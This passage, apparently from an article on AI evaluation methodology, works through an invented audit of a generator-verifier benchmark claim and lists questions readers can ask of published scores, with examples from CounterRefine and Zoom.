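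Testing on a small set similarly exaggerates gains if the evaluator reports only the encouraging results. CounterRefine gained 10.0 points with Claude and 14.0 with GPT-5 on 100 SimpleQA questions, but 4.0 and 5.8 points on all 4,326.

### An audit with invented numbers

In an invented example, a company announces that its model scores 76% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions with verification, up from 61% without it. An auditor has the saved responses and can run both models.

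The auditor first runs a format-only pass on the generator's responses. It finds a stated answer in 80 responses that the company's parser couldn't read, and 50 of these answers are right, which raises the generator's score from 61% to 66%. The recovered answers are right 62.5% of the time, close to the generator's overall accuracy, so the pass probably didn't solve any questions itself. Applying the same pass to the verifier's responses leaves the pipeline at 76%, so format repair accounts for five of the 15 points.

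Next, the auditor compares each answer before and after review. The verifier corrected 140 wrong answers and made 40 correct answers wrong, for a recovery rate of 41% and a harm rate of 6%. The net gain is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 12.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The auditor then runs the verifier without the drafts and scores its answers with the same extraction. It gets 78% right. Sorting the questions by which model was right alone shows where the pipeline gained and lost:

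| Right alone | Questions | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 570 | 562 |
| Only the generator | 90 | 58 |
| Only the verifier | 210 | 124 |
| Neither model | 130 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 |

The verifier repaired 140 answers, but it also answers 124 of those questions correctly on its own. It answers another 86 questions correctly on its own but got them wrong after reading a wrong draft, probably mostly because of anchoring. The pipeline scored 2 points below the verifier alone, with an interval of −4.5 to +0.5, so the drafts may have hurt slightly and almost certainly didn't help much.

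These results support the claim that this generator and verifier together score about 10 points higher than the generator would with better extraction alone. A company that has to use the generator has a good reason to add the verifier if it can afford the second call.

The generator's score is 66%, or 61% if the benchmark is meant to test formatting too, so the results don't show that it can answer 76% of the questions. They also don't show that the verifier found and corrected mistakes in the drafts, because it may have made most of the repairs by solving the questions again. A run with a null draft would show whether the review prompt helped and the drafts hurt, or whether neither had much effect.

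The pipeline is also a poor choice for anyone free to use either model, since the verifier alone does at least as well with one call. The generator still has some value, because it correctly answered 90 questions that the verifier got wrong. A perfect selector, which would pick the correct answer whenever either model gave it, would score 87%.

Finally, the auditor learns that the company tried ten verifier prompts on the same 1,000 questions. If the prompts were about equally good and differed on 10% of outcomes, the 76% score is probably about 1.1 points too high. After that correction, the pipeline would still score higher than the generator, but it would fall further behind the verifier alone. The company should run the chosen prompt on new questions before publishing the score.

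An accurate announcement would be: "Our model scores 66%, or 61% with strict formatting. With a second model checking its answers, the system scores 76%. The second model scores 78% alone."

### When only the final score is public

Without the saved answers, a reader can still ask a few questions, starting with the one that could make the others unnecessary:

1. Could the verifier, or the software that decided when to call it, use the reference answers? If so, the score isn't evidence of ability.
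2. Which model was the verifier, and what does it score alone? If it scores as high as the pipeline, re-solving could explain the whole gain.
3. What does the generator score alone with a similar prompt? The difference is a rough estimate of the gain, including any format repair.
4. How many calls and attempts did each question take, and did the evaluator choose the settings on the test questions?
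5. What happened to unreadable and refused answers?
6. Will the evaluator release the generator's drafts? With these and the final answers, a reader can count the repairs and breaks.

Published scores sometimes give a partial answer. The video-call company Zoom reports 76.3% on the search benchmark DeepSearchQA for a system that combines GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It lists GPT-5 alone at 59.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 56.6%. If the set-ups were comparable, the system improved on either model alone. But Zoom's figure comes from internal tests and the others apparently come from third parties, and the totals don't show how much of any gain came from verification rather than extra calls or searches.

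The verifier's role can be unclear too. In its account of a result on Humanity's Last Exam, Zoom describes using small models to "select or refine outputs". Selecting and refining are different kinds of verification, so readers can't tell from this wording what the score measures.

If a report gives only the final score and neither model's score alone is available, readers cannot conclude anything about the generator or the verifier's effect. A final score of 76% could come from a generator that scores 40% and a verifier that repairs 62% of its errors and breaks 3% of its right answers. It could also come from a generator that scores 80% and a verifier that repairs 20% of its errors and breaks 10% of its right answers. In the second case, verification lowered the score by 4 points.
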